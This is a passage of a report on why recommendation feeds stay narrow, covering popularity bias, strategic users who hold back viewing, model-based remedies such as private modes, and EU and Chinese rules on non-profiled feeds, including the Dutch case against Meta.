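One explanation for narrow feeds is that the system recommends a hit whenever it can't identify a user's favourite. Suppose 50% of users would most enjoy a hit, 35% a moderately popular title and 15% an obscure one. If the system recognises 60% of the users who prefer moderately popular titles and 20% of those who prefer obscure ones, it recommends hits to 76% of users. If better technology raises these rates to 70% and 25%, hits fall to about 72% of recommendations. Moderately popular titles gain 3.5 percentage points, but obscure ones gain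 only 0.75 because few users prefer them and the system has little data about them.

The experiment lasted 60 days, from February to April 2025, and involved 8,559,252 subscribers. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start. The other received every improvement that Netflix released during the period, including new ranking models and new ways of weighting users' actions. None of these changes was designed to promote more or less popular titles.

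As expected, recommendations moved away from the most popular 5% of titles, mostly towards those ranked between the middle and the top 5%. The less popular half of the catalogue hardly gained. Concentration, measured by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (the sum of the squares of all titles' shares), fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for what people played.

Subscribers' viewing hours also rose by 0.37%, and the number of different titles each person played rose by 1.2%. People finished more titles and gave more positive ratings, but the average title they played matched them no better than before, and slightly worse on some measures. The researchers suggest that better recommendations led people to try extra titles they liked a little less than their usual choices.

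In Fedorova and colleagues' model, an improvement like this would mean a lower α. If the system's limit fell from 2.4 to 1.9, opera and chess fans would get what they like without any campaign, but a group of three would still be too small.

The experiment is strong evidence that some of the concentration on hits came from the algorithm's limitations and not from users' tastes. But concentration across all subscribers is different from narrowness in one person's feed. If football fans saw only football and opera fans saw only opera, viewing across the platform could be quite varied while every feed was narrow. The 1.2% rise in the number of different titles per person is more relevant and suggests a small increase in variety. Aridor and colleagues did not study why people chose or avoided particular titles, so their results provide little evidence about restraint.

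### Tastes that users have not discovered

So far, this report has assumed that users know what they like and the system has to find out. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) considers people who have to discover their own tastes. Someone who has never watched opera may skip it because they sincerely think they won't like it, and be wrong.

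In their theory, people experience goods in mixtures, such as an evening of different videos. With two kinds of content, the enjoyment of an evening is

u = a + x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + ε

where a is a known baseline, x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of each kind, β₁ and β₂ are the person's true tastes and ε is random variation. The person estimates their tastes by finding the values that best fit all their past evenings.

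If two kinds of content always come together, the person can't tell which one made the evening enjoyable. Suppose someone has spent ten evenings watching equal amounts of cat videos and opera, one watching only cat videos, and one watching only opera. The table shows the remaining uncertainty about their two tastes, measured as the sum of the variances of the estimates when ε has a variance of 1. The options for the next evening are scaled to the same overall size.

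| Next evening | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 1.048 |
| The usual mixture | 1.045 |
| Only one kind | 0.72 |
| More of one kind and less of the other than usual | 0.55 |

A person learns almost nothing from another evening of the usual mixture. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin prove that, for someone whose tastes and mistakes are unknown, repeating the dominant mixture slows learning the most. They identify this repetition with popularity bias. Breaking up the usual combination speeds learning most in the short term. Over a longer period, trying each kind separately and equally often works best. Twelve evenings spent this way would have left an uncertainty of only 0.33.

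A platform that knew a user's mistakes could prevent the user from correcting them. If someone overrates cat videos by 0.2 and underrates opera by 0.2, an equal mix of the two will on average be as enjoyable as they expect, so they have no reason to change their mind about either.

Whether a company would want to slow customers' learning about their own tastes depends on how it expects them to react. In one version of the theory, a monopolist knows nothing about customers' tastes and must offer the same mixture twice. It does best to offer the popular mixture if it expects customers to be disappointed, and to break up the usual combination if it expects them to be pleasantly surprised. The Netflix results suggest that a large platform can increase viewing by moving away from hits, but they don't show whether subscribers learned anything about their tastes.

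The theory assumes that tastes are fixed and that people draw correct statistical conclusions from their whole history, which few viewers do. Its main lesson probably holds without those assumptions, because people can't learn about something they never try. So a user who avoids opera to protect their feed hides a possible taste from the system, and may also never find out whether they have it.

### Telling the causes apart

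Narrow feeds can look the same whatever caused them, but how people would respond to being offered more of the missing content, or to being convinced that watching it won't affect their later recommendations, depends on the cause.

| Cause of the narrow feed | More of the missing content | Viewing no longer affects the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | People keep skipping it | People watch it when it appears |
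| Too little exploration | People watch it and the system learns | Little change, because it rarely appears |
| Popularity bias | People watch it, but the system may still favour hits | Little change |
| Undiscovered tastes | People may skip it at first and enjoy it later | Little change at first |

The sleep-reminder experiment made the first change on a small scale. People who received unfamiliar content used the app more, and their feeds changed for weeks. Too little exploration by the recommender explains this better than users holding back. The experiment measured average effects rather than motives, so it doesn't rule out that some users skipped the reminders for strategic reasons.

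The Netflix experiment improved what the system could infer from subscribers' behaviour but made neither change. The shift away from hits points to popularity bias as a cause. Restraint may also have contributed, because subscribers who avoided certain titles to protect their recommendations could have been in both groups. The basic model of Fedorova and colleagues separates the causes by assuming that everyone rates truthfully. Any failure in the model must therefore come from the system's limits, but the model can't show how common such failures are.

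Only the music experiment by Cen and colleagues tested directly for strategic behaviour. Because its songs were chosen at random, it could not show whether that behaviour would have narrowed a feed.

A platform could run one experiment to test whether a feed stays narrow because users avoid unfamiliar content to protect their later recommendations, or because the system explores too little. It would show more unfamiliar content to a random set of users and, independently, credibly promise a random set of users that their viewing won't affect later recommendations. If users are holding back, those with the promise should watch more of the unfamiliar content. If the promise makes no difference and people watch the content anyway, the system had probably just failed to show it to them.

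Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence that popularity bias and too little exploration keep feeds narrow is stronger than the evidence that restraint does. Large experiments on real platforms support the first two causes, while the case for restraint rests on models and on what a small number of people say they do.

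## Changing the recommendation rule

The most direct remedy for strategic behaviour is a recommendation rule that accounts for it. Haupt and colleagues propose several such rules but do not test them on the corrected two-group example. The figures for that example below are therefore new calculations from their model.

### Anticipating what users will do

In Theorem 4.1, Haupt and colleagues prove that an adapting recommender serves its users at least as well as a naive one. An adapting recommender could copy the naive recommender's rule. Users respond to the rule, not the reasoning behind it, so they would behave the same way and get the same number of points. Since the adapting recommender chooses the best possible rule, its choice can't be worse than the naive one.

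In the two-group example, the best rule is the one from the truthful equilibrium. It gives users 2.45 points on average, compared with 1.81 in the bad equilibrium. A naive recommender already in the truthful equilibrium would gain nothing by adapting.

The theorem guarantees only that the recommender improves on its own objective, which in this model is also the users' objective. A company that mainly wanted attention could use its understanding of strategic users against them. In Shirali's game, an algorithm that accurately models its users but maximises engagement recommends whatever keeps short-sighted users engaged longest.

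Adapting also requires knowing users' true tastes, which strategic behaviour can hide completely. Under the recommender's rule in the bad equilibrium, minority members would avoid mainstream content whether they liked none of it, 90% of it or all of it. Each possibility would produce the same records, so even a recommender that accounted for strategic behaviour could not distinguish between these tastes, however many users it had.

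### Reacting less to each choice

A recommender may be able to improve its rule without knowing users' tastes exactly. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) considers a designer who makes decisions using data that people can manipulate. The more the decisions depend on the data, the more people manipulate it, and the less informative it becomes. A designer who can commit to a rule should therefore make decisions depend less on the data than would seem best once the data has been collected.

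The same idea works in the two-group example. Suppose that in the bad equilibrium, the recommender served minority content in a random 15% of the cases where mainstream viewing alone would lead it to serve majority content. Watching mainstream content would still add 0.3 points to a minority member's cold start, but the expected loss afterwards would fall from 0.35 to 0.29. Minority members would then watch the mainstream content they like, and majority members would also be truthful.

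The records would now show that the minority likes 90% of mainstream content, so even a naive recommender could switch to the better rule. In the meantime, average points would fall slightly, from 1.81 to 1.78, because the recommender would not use some useful evidence about majority members.

Anything above about 13% would work, so the 15% doesn't need to be exact. But at 15%, minority members gain less than 0.01 points by watching mainstream content, a difference real people would hardly notice. If the recommender ignored half of these cases, minority members would gain 0.13 points and the average would fall to 1.76. Users would also have to know about the change and believe it.

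### Giving a minority more weight

Haupt and colleagues suggest that a recommender could treat a minority as larger than it is. If the minority makes up a share s of users, the recommender acts as though its share were αs, where α is between 1 and 1/s. It multiplies the share of every other group by

(1 − αs) / (1 − s)

so that the shares still add up to 1. With a minority of 45% and α = 1.2, the recommender would assume a minority of 54% and a majority of 46%.

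They compare this to rebalancing a dataset, a common technique in which engineers add copies of a group's records before training a model. With 1,000 users, adding about 196 copies of minority records would have the same effect. But the engineers would first need to know which records came from the minority, which is part of what a recommender is built to infer.

There is a case for giving minorities more weight even without strategic users. Haupt proves that if a recommender measures both groups' tastes equally reliably and tries to serve everyone well, minority content's share of recommendations can't exceed the minority's share of users, and may be much smaller. Suppose 10% of users belong to the minority, and the recommender has a noisy score for each user, normally distributed with a mean of 0 for the minority and 1 for the majority, and a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. The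 table shows the effect of doubling the minority's weight.

| | True weight (10%) | Doubled weight (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Minority content as a share of recommendations | 6.2% | 10.3% |
| Minority members who get minority content | 46% | 62% |
| Majority members who get minority content | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| Users who get their own group's content | 93.0% | 92.1% |

Doubling the weight brings the share of minority content close to the minority's share of users, but it also gives more majority members the wrong content and slightly lowers overall accuracy.

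Proposition 4.3 extends the idea to strategic users. It covers two groups, one of which distorts its consumption. If the recommender gives that group more weight and its members keep consuming the same way, they get their group's content at least as often as before. They could instead consume a little more truthfully, enjoy the cold start more and still be recognised as often as before. The proposition does not show that users would do either. Haupt and colleagues also warn that the recommender may misclassify more people in other groups.

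Both the benefit and the harm can be large. In the earlier variant, each group likes only half of mainstream content and the minority is 48% of users. In one naive equilibrium of that variant, minority members watch minority content they dislike so that the recommender recognises them. With α = 1.2, there is an equilibrium in which the recommender serves minority content to everyone who has watched no majority content. Minority members can then watch only what they like, and their points rise from 0.85 to 1.94. The majority's points fall from 2.14 to 0.96, and the average falls from 1.52 to 1.43.

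In the main example, over-representing the minority does not help. Minority members never watch mainstream content in the bad equilibrium, so the recommender assigns zero probability that a user who has watched some is in the minority, and multiplying that probability by α leaves it at zero. Users with empty records already get minority content, so their recommendations don't change either, and minority members keep avoiding mainstream content.

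Over-representing the minority could even create the bad equilibrium, which is possible only if the recommender's estimate of the minority's share of users is at least about 43.5%. If the true share were 40%, an accurate estimate would rule out the bad equilibrium, but raising the estimate to 44% would make it possible. Lowering the estimate for the 45% minority to 43% would remove the bad equilibrium and leave the truthful one, in which minority members would get 2.40 points instead of 2.10. A company that didn't know why a minority was behaving as it did could easily adjust the weight in the wrong direction.

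### Recommending the same content to everyone

Users have no reason to act strategically if nothing they do affects their recommendations. Haupt and colleagues point out that in their example, a recommender could serve mainstream content to everyone. The table compares this rule with the others.

| Rule in the two-group example | Minority | Majority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad equilibrium | 2.10 | 1.57 | 1.81 |
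| Bad equilibrium with the minority over-represented | 2.10 | 1.57 | 1.81 |
| Ignoring 15% of decisive mainstream viewing | 2.11 | 1.52 | 1.78 |
| Mainstream content for everyone | 2.40 | 2.43 | 2.42 |
| Adapting recommender | 2.40 | 2.49 | 2.45 |

Dropping personalisation gives nearly all the benefit of adapting here, and it requires much less knowledge, because the only necessary fact is that both groups like mainstream content. In the bad equilibrium, however, the recommender's records make it appear that users like 55% of mainstream content on average, when the true figure is 90%. The change would therefore look unpromising beforehand, although the records would become accurate once users no longer had a reason to avoid anything.

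The rule works well in this example because mainstream content is almost as good as each group's favourite. Compared with perfect recommendations, a user loses the future weight times how much more they like their favourite type than mainstream content, which is 0.2 points for the majority and nothing for the minority. In the variant where both groups like only half of mainstream content, the rule leaves users worse off on average. Serving mainstream content to everyone gives an average of 1.30 points, compared with 1.45 and 1.52 in the two naive equilibria described earlier.

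Personalisation seems to be very valuable on real platforms. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) uses the viewing histories of two million American Netflix users to estimate what would happen under simpler recommenders.

| Replacement for Netflix's recommender | Estimated change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, the kind of method Netflix used ten years earlier | −4% |
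| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

The first two replacements would also make viewing much less varied across the catalogue. Moderately popular titles, which appeal strongly to a sizeable but specific audience, gain the most from personalisation. These estimates come from a model, which the researchers checked against an experiment that randomly changed how prominently Netflix displayed different kinds of titles. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead of a given title correlated at 0.86 with the experimental results.

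The 12% figure measures engagement, and Zielnicki and colleagues decline to draw precise conclusions about how much users benefit. The figure may also overstate the loss, because the model infers tastes from what people watched under the current system. If some subscribers avoid titles to protect their recommendations, the model can't predict that they would start watching those titles once everybody got the same recommendations.

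*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) also found greater variety with personalisation, in a live test on a news site. Readers with personalised recommendations read a broader range of articles each day than a control group, and the articles they saw and clicked on were less popular. A platform that gave up personalisation to protect people with unusual tastes might therefore show them less of what they like.

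### What makes an algorithm trustworthy

A better aim might be to keep personalisation but remove users' reasons for acting strategically. Cen and colleagues propose this in their 2023 paper. They call an algorithm κ-trustworthy (κ is the Greek letter kappa) for a user if it meets two conditions:

1. The user can't get a higher long-run payoff by acting strategically than by acting myopically.
2. The user's long-run payoff from acting myopically is at least κ.

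The first condition is a form of what economists call strategy-proofness. Cen and colleagues show why it isn't enough with the example of a platform that recommends only videos that everybody dislikes. Users do best to ignore every video, whether or not they think about later recommendations. The platform therefore meets the first condition, because nobody gains from strategic behaviour, even though it is useless to everyone. The second condition rules out such a platform for any κ above zero. A user who demands more from a platform before trusting it has a higher κ.

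The film recommender described earlier fails the first condition for the horror fan, who gets a better feed by ignoring a comedy they like. If its model of horror fans included a 1% chance of a click on a comedy, the recommender would be trustworthy for this user at any κ up to about 0.79.

Trustworthiness depends on the user as well as the algorithm. In the two-group example, recommending mainstream content to everyone meets both conditions for each group, with an average payoff of 0.9 per recommendation. It would fail the second condition for a user who disliked mainstream content.

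The definition gives companies a goal but no method for reaching it. To check the first condition, a company would have to know how much each user could gain from strategic behaviour, which depends on what the user wants. Cen and colleagues doubt that companies can model this reliably in complex settings. People differ greatly, their behaviour depends on things the platform can't observe, and a social media company would have to predict how each user would respond to any possible feed. Adding more user models may not help, since a richer set can make outcomes worse.

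Delaying the use of new data does not help in Cen and colleagues' model, because users care about where their recommendations eventually settle and not about how long that takes. A delay could help in Haupt and colleagues' model, because it would lower the weight on the future, and the bad equilibrium disappears when that weight is below about 1.74. Cen and colleagues think their own assumption is closer to how people reason. People who avoid a video because "the algorithm will think I like this" probably have no particular date in mind.

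Cen and colleagues recommend reducing what users can gain from strategic behaviour until it isn't worth the effort. One way is to offer several algorithms, as Twitter did with its personalised, chronological and trending feeds. Suppose someone sometimes wants junk videos and sometimes wants healthy ones, but YouTube's algorithm can model only one of these moods. The user might do better by watching YouTube in only one mood, or by keeping two accounts. If YouTube offered several feeds, they could pick the one that suits their mood. Cen and colleagues argue that users do at least as well as with a single algorithm because they can ignore the others. But users may still hold back within a personalised feed, so offering a choice does not necessarily make every feed trustworthy. Cen and colleagues also recommend better ways for users to give feedback, but this depends on whether the feedback is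 truthful.

### Methods that learn from strategic users

Recent research offers few methods that a recommender could use to learn from strategic users. The review of earlier work in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) suggests that studies of strategic behaviour in recommendation have focused on the people who supply content. Some methods, for example, use feedback from after a click to detect suppliers who have manipulated their click rates, and may exclude them from recommendations. A platform can hardly treat strategic users the same way by excluding viewers who skip videos they like.

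*Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) deals with strategic users whose preferences are unknown. Its method learns from their actions alone to make recommendations that no user has much reason to reject. The main difficulty is that one user's best choice depends on what others do. For example, a recommended action may be worth taking only if other people follow their own recommendations. This is a different problem from that of a user who skips a cat video to protect their future feed.

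*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models individual users who click less to try to stop recommended content from changing their opinions. It leaves to future research platform policies that adapt to those changes.

Vo and colleagues' loan method comes closer to estimating what strategic people want. It is manageable partly because applicants differ in only one unknown number, their sensitivity to the cost of changing their application. A recommender would have to estimate each user's taste for many kinds of content, how far ahead the user looks, and how the user thinks the algorithm works.

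Methods that discourage manipulation can also make a system less useful. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes research on training AI models from people's stated preferences, which people may misreport to influence the result. It reports a trade-off between giving people a reason to be truthful and the quality of the final model. Serving mainstream content to everyone is an extreme case of the same trade-off, because the recommender ignores what users do and so gives them no reason to mislead it.

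The drawbacks of changing the rule may affect some users more than others. Fedorova and colleagues cite several studies that found unequal outcomes between groups when algorithms were designed to withstand strategic behaviour. Most of these studies looked at classification problems, such as deciding who qualifies for something. A company would therefore need to check results for each group as well as the average.

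No company appears to have published a live test of a recommendation rule designed for strategic users. The Netflix and news studies measure the value of personalisation, but they don't test whether people become more truthful when a platform reacts less strongly to what they watch.

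## Telling users which behaviour will count

A better recommendation rule changes strategic users' behaviour only if they know about it and believe the platform follows it. In Haupt and colleagues' second remedy, the company promises that certain viewing won't affect a user's later recommendations, so a user who believes the promise has no reason to hold back. Some platforms already offer private modes, and European law gives users of the largest platforms the right to a feed that isn't based on profiling.

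### An automatic private mode

Haupt and colleagues propose a private mode that turns on automatically whenever a user watches a certain type of content. Cat videos, for example, might carry a label explaining that watching or skipping them won't change what the user sees later. Everything else the user watched would count as before.

Formally, let g be the recommendation rule, qⱼ the number of items of type j that a user consumed, and q₋ⱼ the user's counts for all other types. The recommender commits to ignoring type j if it limits itself to rules for which

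g(qⱼ, q₋ⱼ) = g(qⱼ′, q₋ⱼ)

for any two counts qⱼ and qⱼ′. Someone who watched two football clips and no cat videos must then get the same recommendations as someone who watched two football clips and ten cat videos.

If users believe the promise, they have no reason to distort their consumption of type j, however much they care about the future.

Haupt and colleagues claim less in Proposition 4.5. They consider a user who distorts their consumption of an "uninformative" type of content, and claim that some consumption plan and some rule would give a better cold start. They don't define "uninformative" exactly, but they suggest content that almost everyone likes or that every group finds mediocre. The proof sets the user's consumption equal to their taste, which would improve the cold start with or without a commitment. It leaves out later recommendations, where the remedy could do harm.

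### Why the general guarantee fails

Proposition 4.4 is meant to rule out such harm. According to the proposition, the ability to make these commitments never lowers welfare, because limiting a player's options can't create new equilibria.

In general, taking away a better option can turn a poor outcome into an equilibrium. Suppose a café sells soup and sandwiches, and a customer prefers soup. Buying a sandwich is not an equilibrium, because the customer would do better with soup. If the café stops selling soup, buying a sandwich becomes an equilibrium, and the customer is worse off.

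The same thing can happen in the two-group example. Suppose the recommender commits to ignoring majority content. It can no longer identify football fans by the football they watch, so mainstream content becomes its best choice for anyone who has watched no minority content. Without the commitment, this outcome would not be an equilibrium, because the recommender would do better to serve football to people who had watched some. Minority members get 2.40 points, and majority members get 2.43, down from 2.49 in the truthful equilibrium.

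A weaker version of the proposition is true. A company that could foresee the result of every possible commitment would never lose by having the option to commit, since it could decline. But a naive recommender misjudges how users will respond, so it can't be relied on to choose well.

### Ignoring mainstream viewing in the two-group example

Suppose that, in the bad equilibrium, the company promises that its recommender will ignore mainstream viewing. Minority members can then watch the cat videos they like, which adds 0.3 points to their cold start. The effect on later recommendations depends on how the company may still use the data.

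In the best case, the promise covers only each person's own recommendations, and the company still counts how often users as a whole watch the mainstream content they are offered. Once everyone is truthful, they watch it 90% of the time. The recommender learns that mainstream content is a good choice for users it has little data on, and serves majority content only to people who have watched some of that content before. Minority members get 2.40 points and majority members 2.49, the same as with an adapting recommender.

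The promise has no downside here, because the best rule doesn't use mainstream viewing anyway. Both groups like 90% of cat videos, so watching one reveals nothing about a user's group. Watching them seemed informative only while minority members were avoiding cat videos.

The company needs only an anonymous total of likes for the cat videos and doesn't have to know which group watched them. If users like 90% of the videos overall, mainstream content must be worth about 0.90 per recommendation to users who have watched neither majority nor minority content. Majority content is worth only 0.54 to them on average, and minority content 0.41.

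Haupt and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion in their Example 4.6, where ignoring mainstream content improves the minority's cold start but worsens its later recommendations. They reason that the recommender loses one way of recognising majority members. In the corrected example, 39% of all users are majority members who have watched no majority content, and about a third are minority members who have watched no minority content. If the recommender has to choose between majority and minority content for these people, it chooses majority content.

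Minority members would then be much worse off. They would watch all minority content, including the tenth they dislike, and the recommender would still identify only 28% of them. Their points from the cold start would rise from 0.30 to 0.57, but their points from later recommendations would fall from 1.80 to 0.51.

The two results differ because Haupt and colleagues consider only majority and minority content for these users. Their formal condition restricts the data the rule may use but not the content it may serve. The loss occurs only if the company also stops recommending mainstream content, or stops learning how popular it is.

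| | Minority | Majority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad equilibrium | 2.10 | 1.57 | 1.81 |
| Mainstream viewing ignored, and mainstream content never recommended | 1.08 | 2.63 | 1.93 |
| Mainstream viewing ignored for individuals but counted in total | 2.40 | 2.49 | 2.45 |

Even in the best case, the change could start badly, because the company would have to choose its first rule from old records. In those records, mainstream and majority content look equally good for users who have watched neither majority nor minority content. If the company chose majority content for these users, many minority members would be shown football until the company had the new totals.

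The old records also don't show which content to ignore, because in the bad equilibrium each group treats football and cat videos alike. A wrong guess would do little harm in this example, because ignoring football also leads to a much better equilibrium than the bad one. In general, the company would need some other evidence of what people like.

Ignoring mainstream viewing is also less attractive when mainstream content is less popular. In the variant described earlier, where each group likes only half of the mainstream content, there is an equilibrium in which minority members get 1.78 points by avoiding that content. A commitment to ignore mainstream viewing removes this equilibrium, even if the company still counts total viewing. In the remaining equilibrium, minority members get 0.85 points and majority members get 2.14. The average rises from 1.45 to 1.52, but the minority loses more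 than half of its points because it can no longer protect itself by avoiding mainstream content.

### Private modes that users control

Existing products mostly leave users to decide which behaviour should not count. Spotify has private sessions and lets listeners exclude playlists from their "taste profile". YouTube users can pause their watch history or delete videos from it. In 2023 TikTok introduced a way to refresh the "For You" feed, and in 2024 Instagram announced a similar reset.

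These features differ in when the user has to act, which affects how useful they are to someone worried about the next cat video. In the earlier example, skipping the video was worth 36 points and watching it was worth 30, because watching it would make the other nine videos cat videos too. The table assumes that each feature works as the user hopes, and leaves out the effort of using it.

| Feature | When the user acts | Points |
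|---|---|---|
| Automatic private mode | Never | 39 |
| Private session or paused history | Before watching | 39 |
| Excluding or deleting the video | Just after watching | 39 |
| Reset | After one more cat video | 38 |
| Reset | After three more cat videos | 36 |

A user may still prefer to skip if the nuisance of changing a setting exceeds 3 points. That seems unlikely for one planned evening of cat videos but quite possible for a video that appears without warning in a fast-moving feed. Private sessions suit people who know in advance what they want to watch, while deleting an item afterwards works better for a feed, provided the user remembers to do it.

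The option to reset does less to stop people from holding back than the table suggests, because a reset also erases what the system has correctly learned. A user with years of history might reasonably still skip a cat video they would like to watch, to avoid ever needing a reset.

Voluntary private modes have another limitation. A mode that leaves out even anonymous totals helps the people who use it but doesn't correct the recommender error that made them need it. In the two-group example, if minority members in the bad equilibrium could watch mainstream content without any record, they would do so and get 2.40 points. But the recommender's records would not change, so it would still wrongly infer that the minority dislikes mainstream content. Majority members would stay at 1.57 points, for an average of 1.95.

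### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has separate rules on explaining recommendations and on offering a feed without profiling (Council of the European Union, 2022). Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language, in their terms and conditions, which criteria matter most in their recommendations and why. If a platform offers several options, users must be able to change their choice at any time, directly from the part of the site or app where the recommendations appear.

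Article 38 applies to very large platforms, those the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must offer at least one option that does not use profiling for each of their recommender systems. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their interests.

Under the duty to explain, users learn roughly which behaviour counts, but the duty does not make that behaviour count less. According to *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, platforms do not have to disclose every criterion or how much weight each one has. A user might learn that viewing time matters without learning whether watching one cat video is enough to change the feed.

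The right to a feed without profiling comes closer to a private mode, but only if what people watch there does not affect their profiled feed when they return to it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed this point in September 2026. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) say that platforms should not keep collecting and processing personal data to profile a user while the non-profiled option is active. The GDPR is the EU's general data protection law.

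The EDPB was more specific in a consultation draft (2025). It stated that platforms could not lawfully profile people during that time to prepare for their return or to improve later recommendations, even if they switched between the two feeds several times a day. It also advised platforms not to keep a history of users' choices between feeds, which could otherwise become another signal for users to worry about.

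If platforms follow this guidance, a strategic user can watch cat videos in the non-profiled feed without affecting their profiled feed. The guidance also seems to let platforms keep an anonymous total, since a total doesn't evaluate any particular person. But guidelines are regulators' interpretation of the law, and a court could disagree.

The legal right is also clumsier than the automatic private mode proposed by Haupt and colleagues, which would let people keep their personalised feed while the recommender ignored one type of content. Under Article 38, people have to leave the personalised feed whenever they don't want their viewing to count.

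### The Dutch case against Meta

A right to switch is little use if the platform keeps switching users back. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, sued Meta over this in September 2025. Fabbri (2026) explains in *Ineffective by design* that Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed whenever they opened a new session or moved between sections of the apps. Someone who had switched to the non-profiled feed to watch something privately could therefore have their viewing counted again without choosing to.

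On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had breached Articles 27 and 38. It rejected the idea that users choose to return to profiling by moving to another section, and found that having to repeat the same choice causes "choice fatigue". It ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choices when they reopened the apps or moved around in them, and to make the option without profiling easier to find.

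Meta argued that the changes would take six to twelve months. It introduced them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, though around 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March because of technical problems.

In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders on 10 March. By then Meta had stopped contesting the breach in that appeal, though it still disagreed with the finding and planned to fight it in separate proceedings. The court kept the penalty at €100,000 per day of non-compliance but raised the maximum from €5 million to €10 million, partly because Meta would have reached the lower limit so quickly. The penalties now stop growing after 100 days instead of 50. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million.

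Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will consider whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. Fabbri notes that a ruling for Meta might let it restore the version used in the rest of the EU.

The orders make the choice of feed more dependable, but they don't cover what Meta records while people use it. Dutch users still depend on the data protection rules for that. The alternative feed may also be too limited for much private exploration. According to *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom*, by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, this feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, in chronological order. Someone who wanted to find out whether they like opera would first have to follow some opera accounts.

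Bits of Freedom also complained that the non-profiled version lacked important functions. The appeal court did not rule on whether this was lawful, because the organisation had not attached a claim to the complaint. If people lose useful functions by switching, it may still seem easier to stay in the profiled feed and hold back.

### Enforcement against harmful feeds

When Fabbri wrote in July 2026, the European Commission, the main enforcer of the DSA against very large platforms, had not published an official interpretation of the duty to make feed choices accessible. Its recent cases have concentrated on harmful design. Its preliminary findings against TikTok in February 2026 listed the highly personalised recommender among the app's addictive features, along with autoplay and infinite scroll (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). Fabbri describes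 similar preliminary findings against Meta in July.

A further finding against TikTok, on 6 November 2026, is closer to the problem of strategic users. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more someone interacts with a type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends. The Commission is worried about videos on subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image, but the same mechanism gives the cat lover a reason to skip cat videos.

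If TikTok had to weaken this effect, users would have less reason to hold back. In the cat video example, suppose that watching one cat video causes extra cat videos to replace a share c of the nine remaining videos. Watching is then worth 39 − 9c points and skipping is worth 36, so the user watches if c is less than one third. TikTok would not have to promise anything about data, but the user would have to notice that the feed no longer fills up so easily. However, the finding is preliminary. It concerns how TikTok assesses and reduces risks to its users, and does not require any particular limit.

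### China's rules on tags and opting out

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, which took effect in March 2022, combine several of these approaches. Platforms must tell users that they use recommendation algorithms and publish the algorithms' basic principles, purposes and main workings. They must also offer an option that doesn't target users' personal characteristics, or a convenient way to turn recommendation off. Users must be able to select or delete the tags about their personal characteristics that the platform uses for recommendations.

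Deleting a tag works like excluding a video after watching it. A user who can easily remove a "cats" tag has much less to fear from watching one cat video. Deleting a tag is also more precise than the European right to leave the profiled feed, because the user can correct one inference and keep the rest. But it helps only if the tags determine what the system recommends. A system that finds patterns in millions of viewing histories might keep recommending cat videos after the user deletes the tag.

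Turning recommendation off doesn't fully remove users' reason to act strategically unless the platform also ignores what they watch while it is off. The Chinese users Li and colleagues interviewed mostly steered their feeds by swiping, searching and clicking, so formal controls evidently don't stop people from using ordinary behaviour as a signal.

### Explaining an algorithm can redirect behaviour

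Better explanations reduce distortion when users have exaggerated fears, but can increase it when users underestimate the risk. In the cat video example, the user skips if they think there is more than a one in three chance that the feed will fill with cat videos. Someone who thinks the chance is one half will start to watch after learning that it is one tenth. If they think it is one tenth and learn that it is one half, they will start to skip.

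Explanations can also move strategic behaviour from one action to another. In the music experiment, people pressed "like" more or less often depending on which signals they thought mattered. This need not be harmful. If users learn that only likes count, they can watch as many cat videos as they want without pressing "like". They no longer give up any enjoyment, but the company has to interpret likes that some people give strategically.

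Explaining the rule would not help in the bad equilibrium, where everyone already understands it. It might even help to create that equilibrium, which can break down if as few as about a tenth of minority members are myopic. If the explanation made these users strategic, the recommender would lose the evidence that keeps its estimates accurate. To improve strategic behaviour, a company has to change which behaviour counts as well as explain the rule.

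A modern feed is also hard to explain in a way that lets people predict it. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) propose that people can predict an algorithm only if it meets three conditions. It must use a concept that readily comes to mind, the concept must form a single idea, and the person and the algorithm must apply it the same way.

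They tested this with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts. Each participant saw a feed ranked by one of the algorithms, with no description of how it worked, and then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. People were most accurate when an algorithm met all three conditions, and close to guessing when it failed any of them. The software's complexity mattered less. Participants could predict some algorithms built on large language models but not some that only counted words.

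By this standard, publishing a scoring formula like X's would probably not enable many people to predict their feeds. A promise such as "Cat videos don't count" is much simpler. "Mainstream content doesn't count" is harder because users and the company may disagree about what is mainstream, but with a label on each video, users wouldn't have to guess. However, the study did not test such promises or ask people to predict how their own behaviour would change a feed.

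### Why users might not believe a promise

In Haupt and colleagues' model, users can see whether the recommender's rule keeps the promise, but real users can't. Someone who watches a cat video and then sees more cat videos can't tell whether the company broke its promise, other people's behaviour changed the feed, or the videos appeared by chance.

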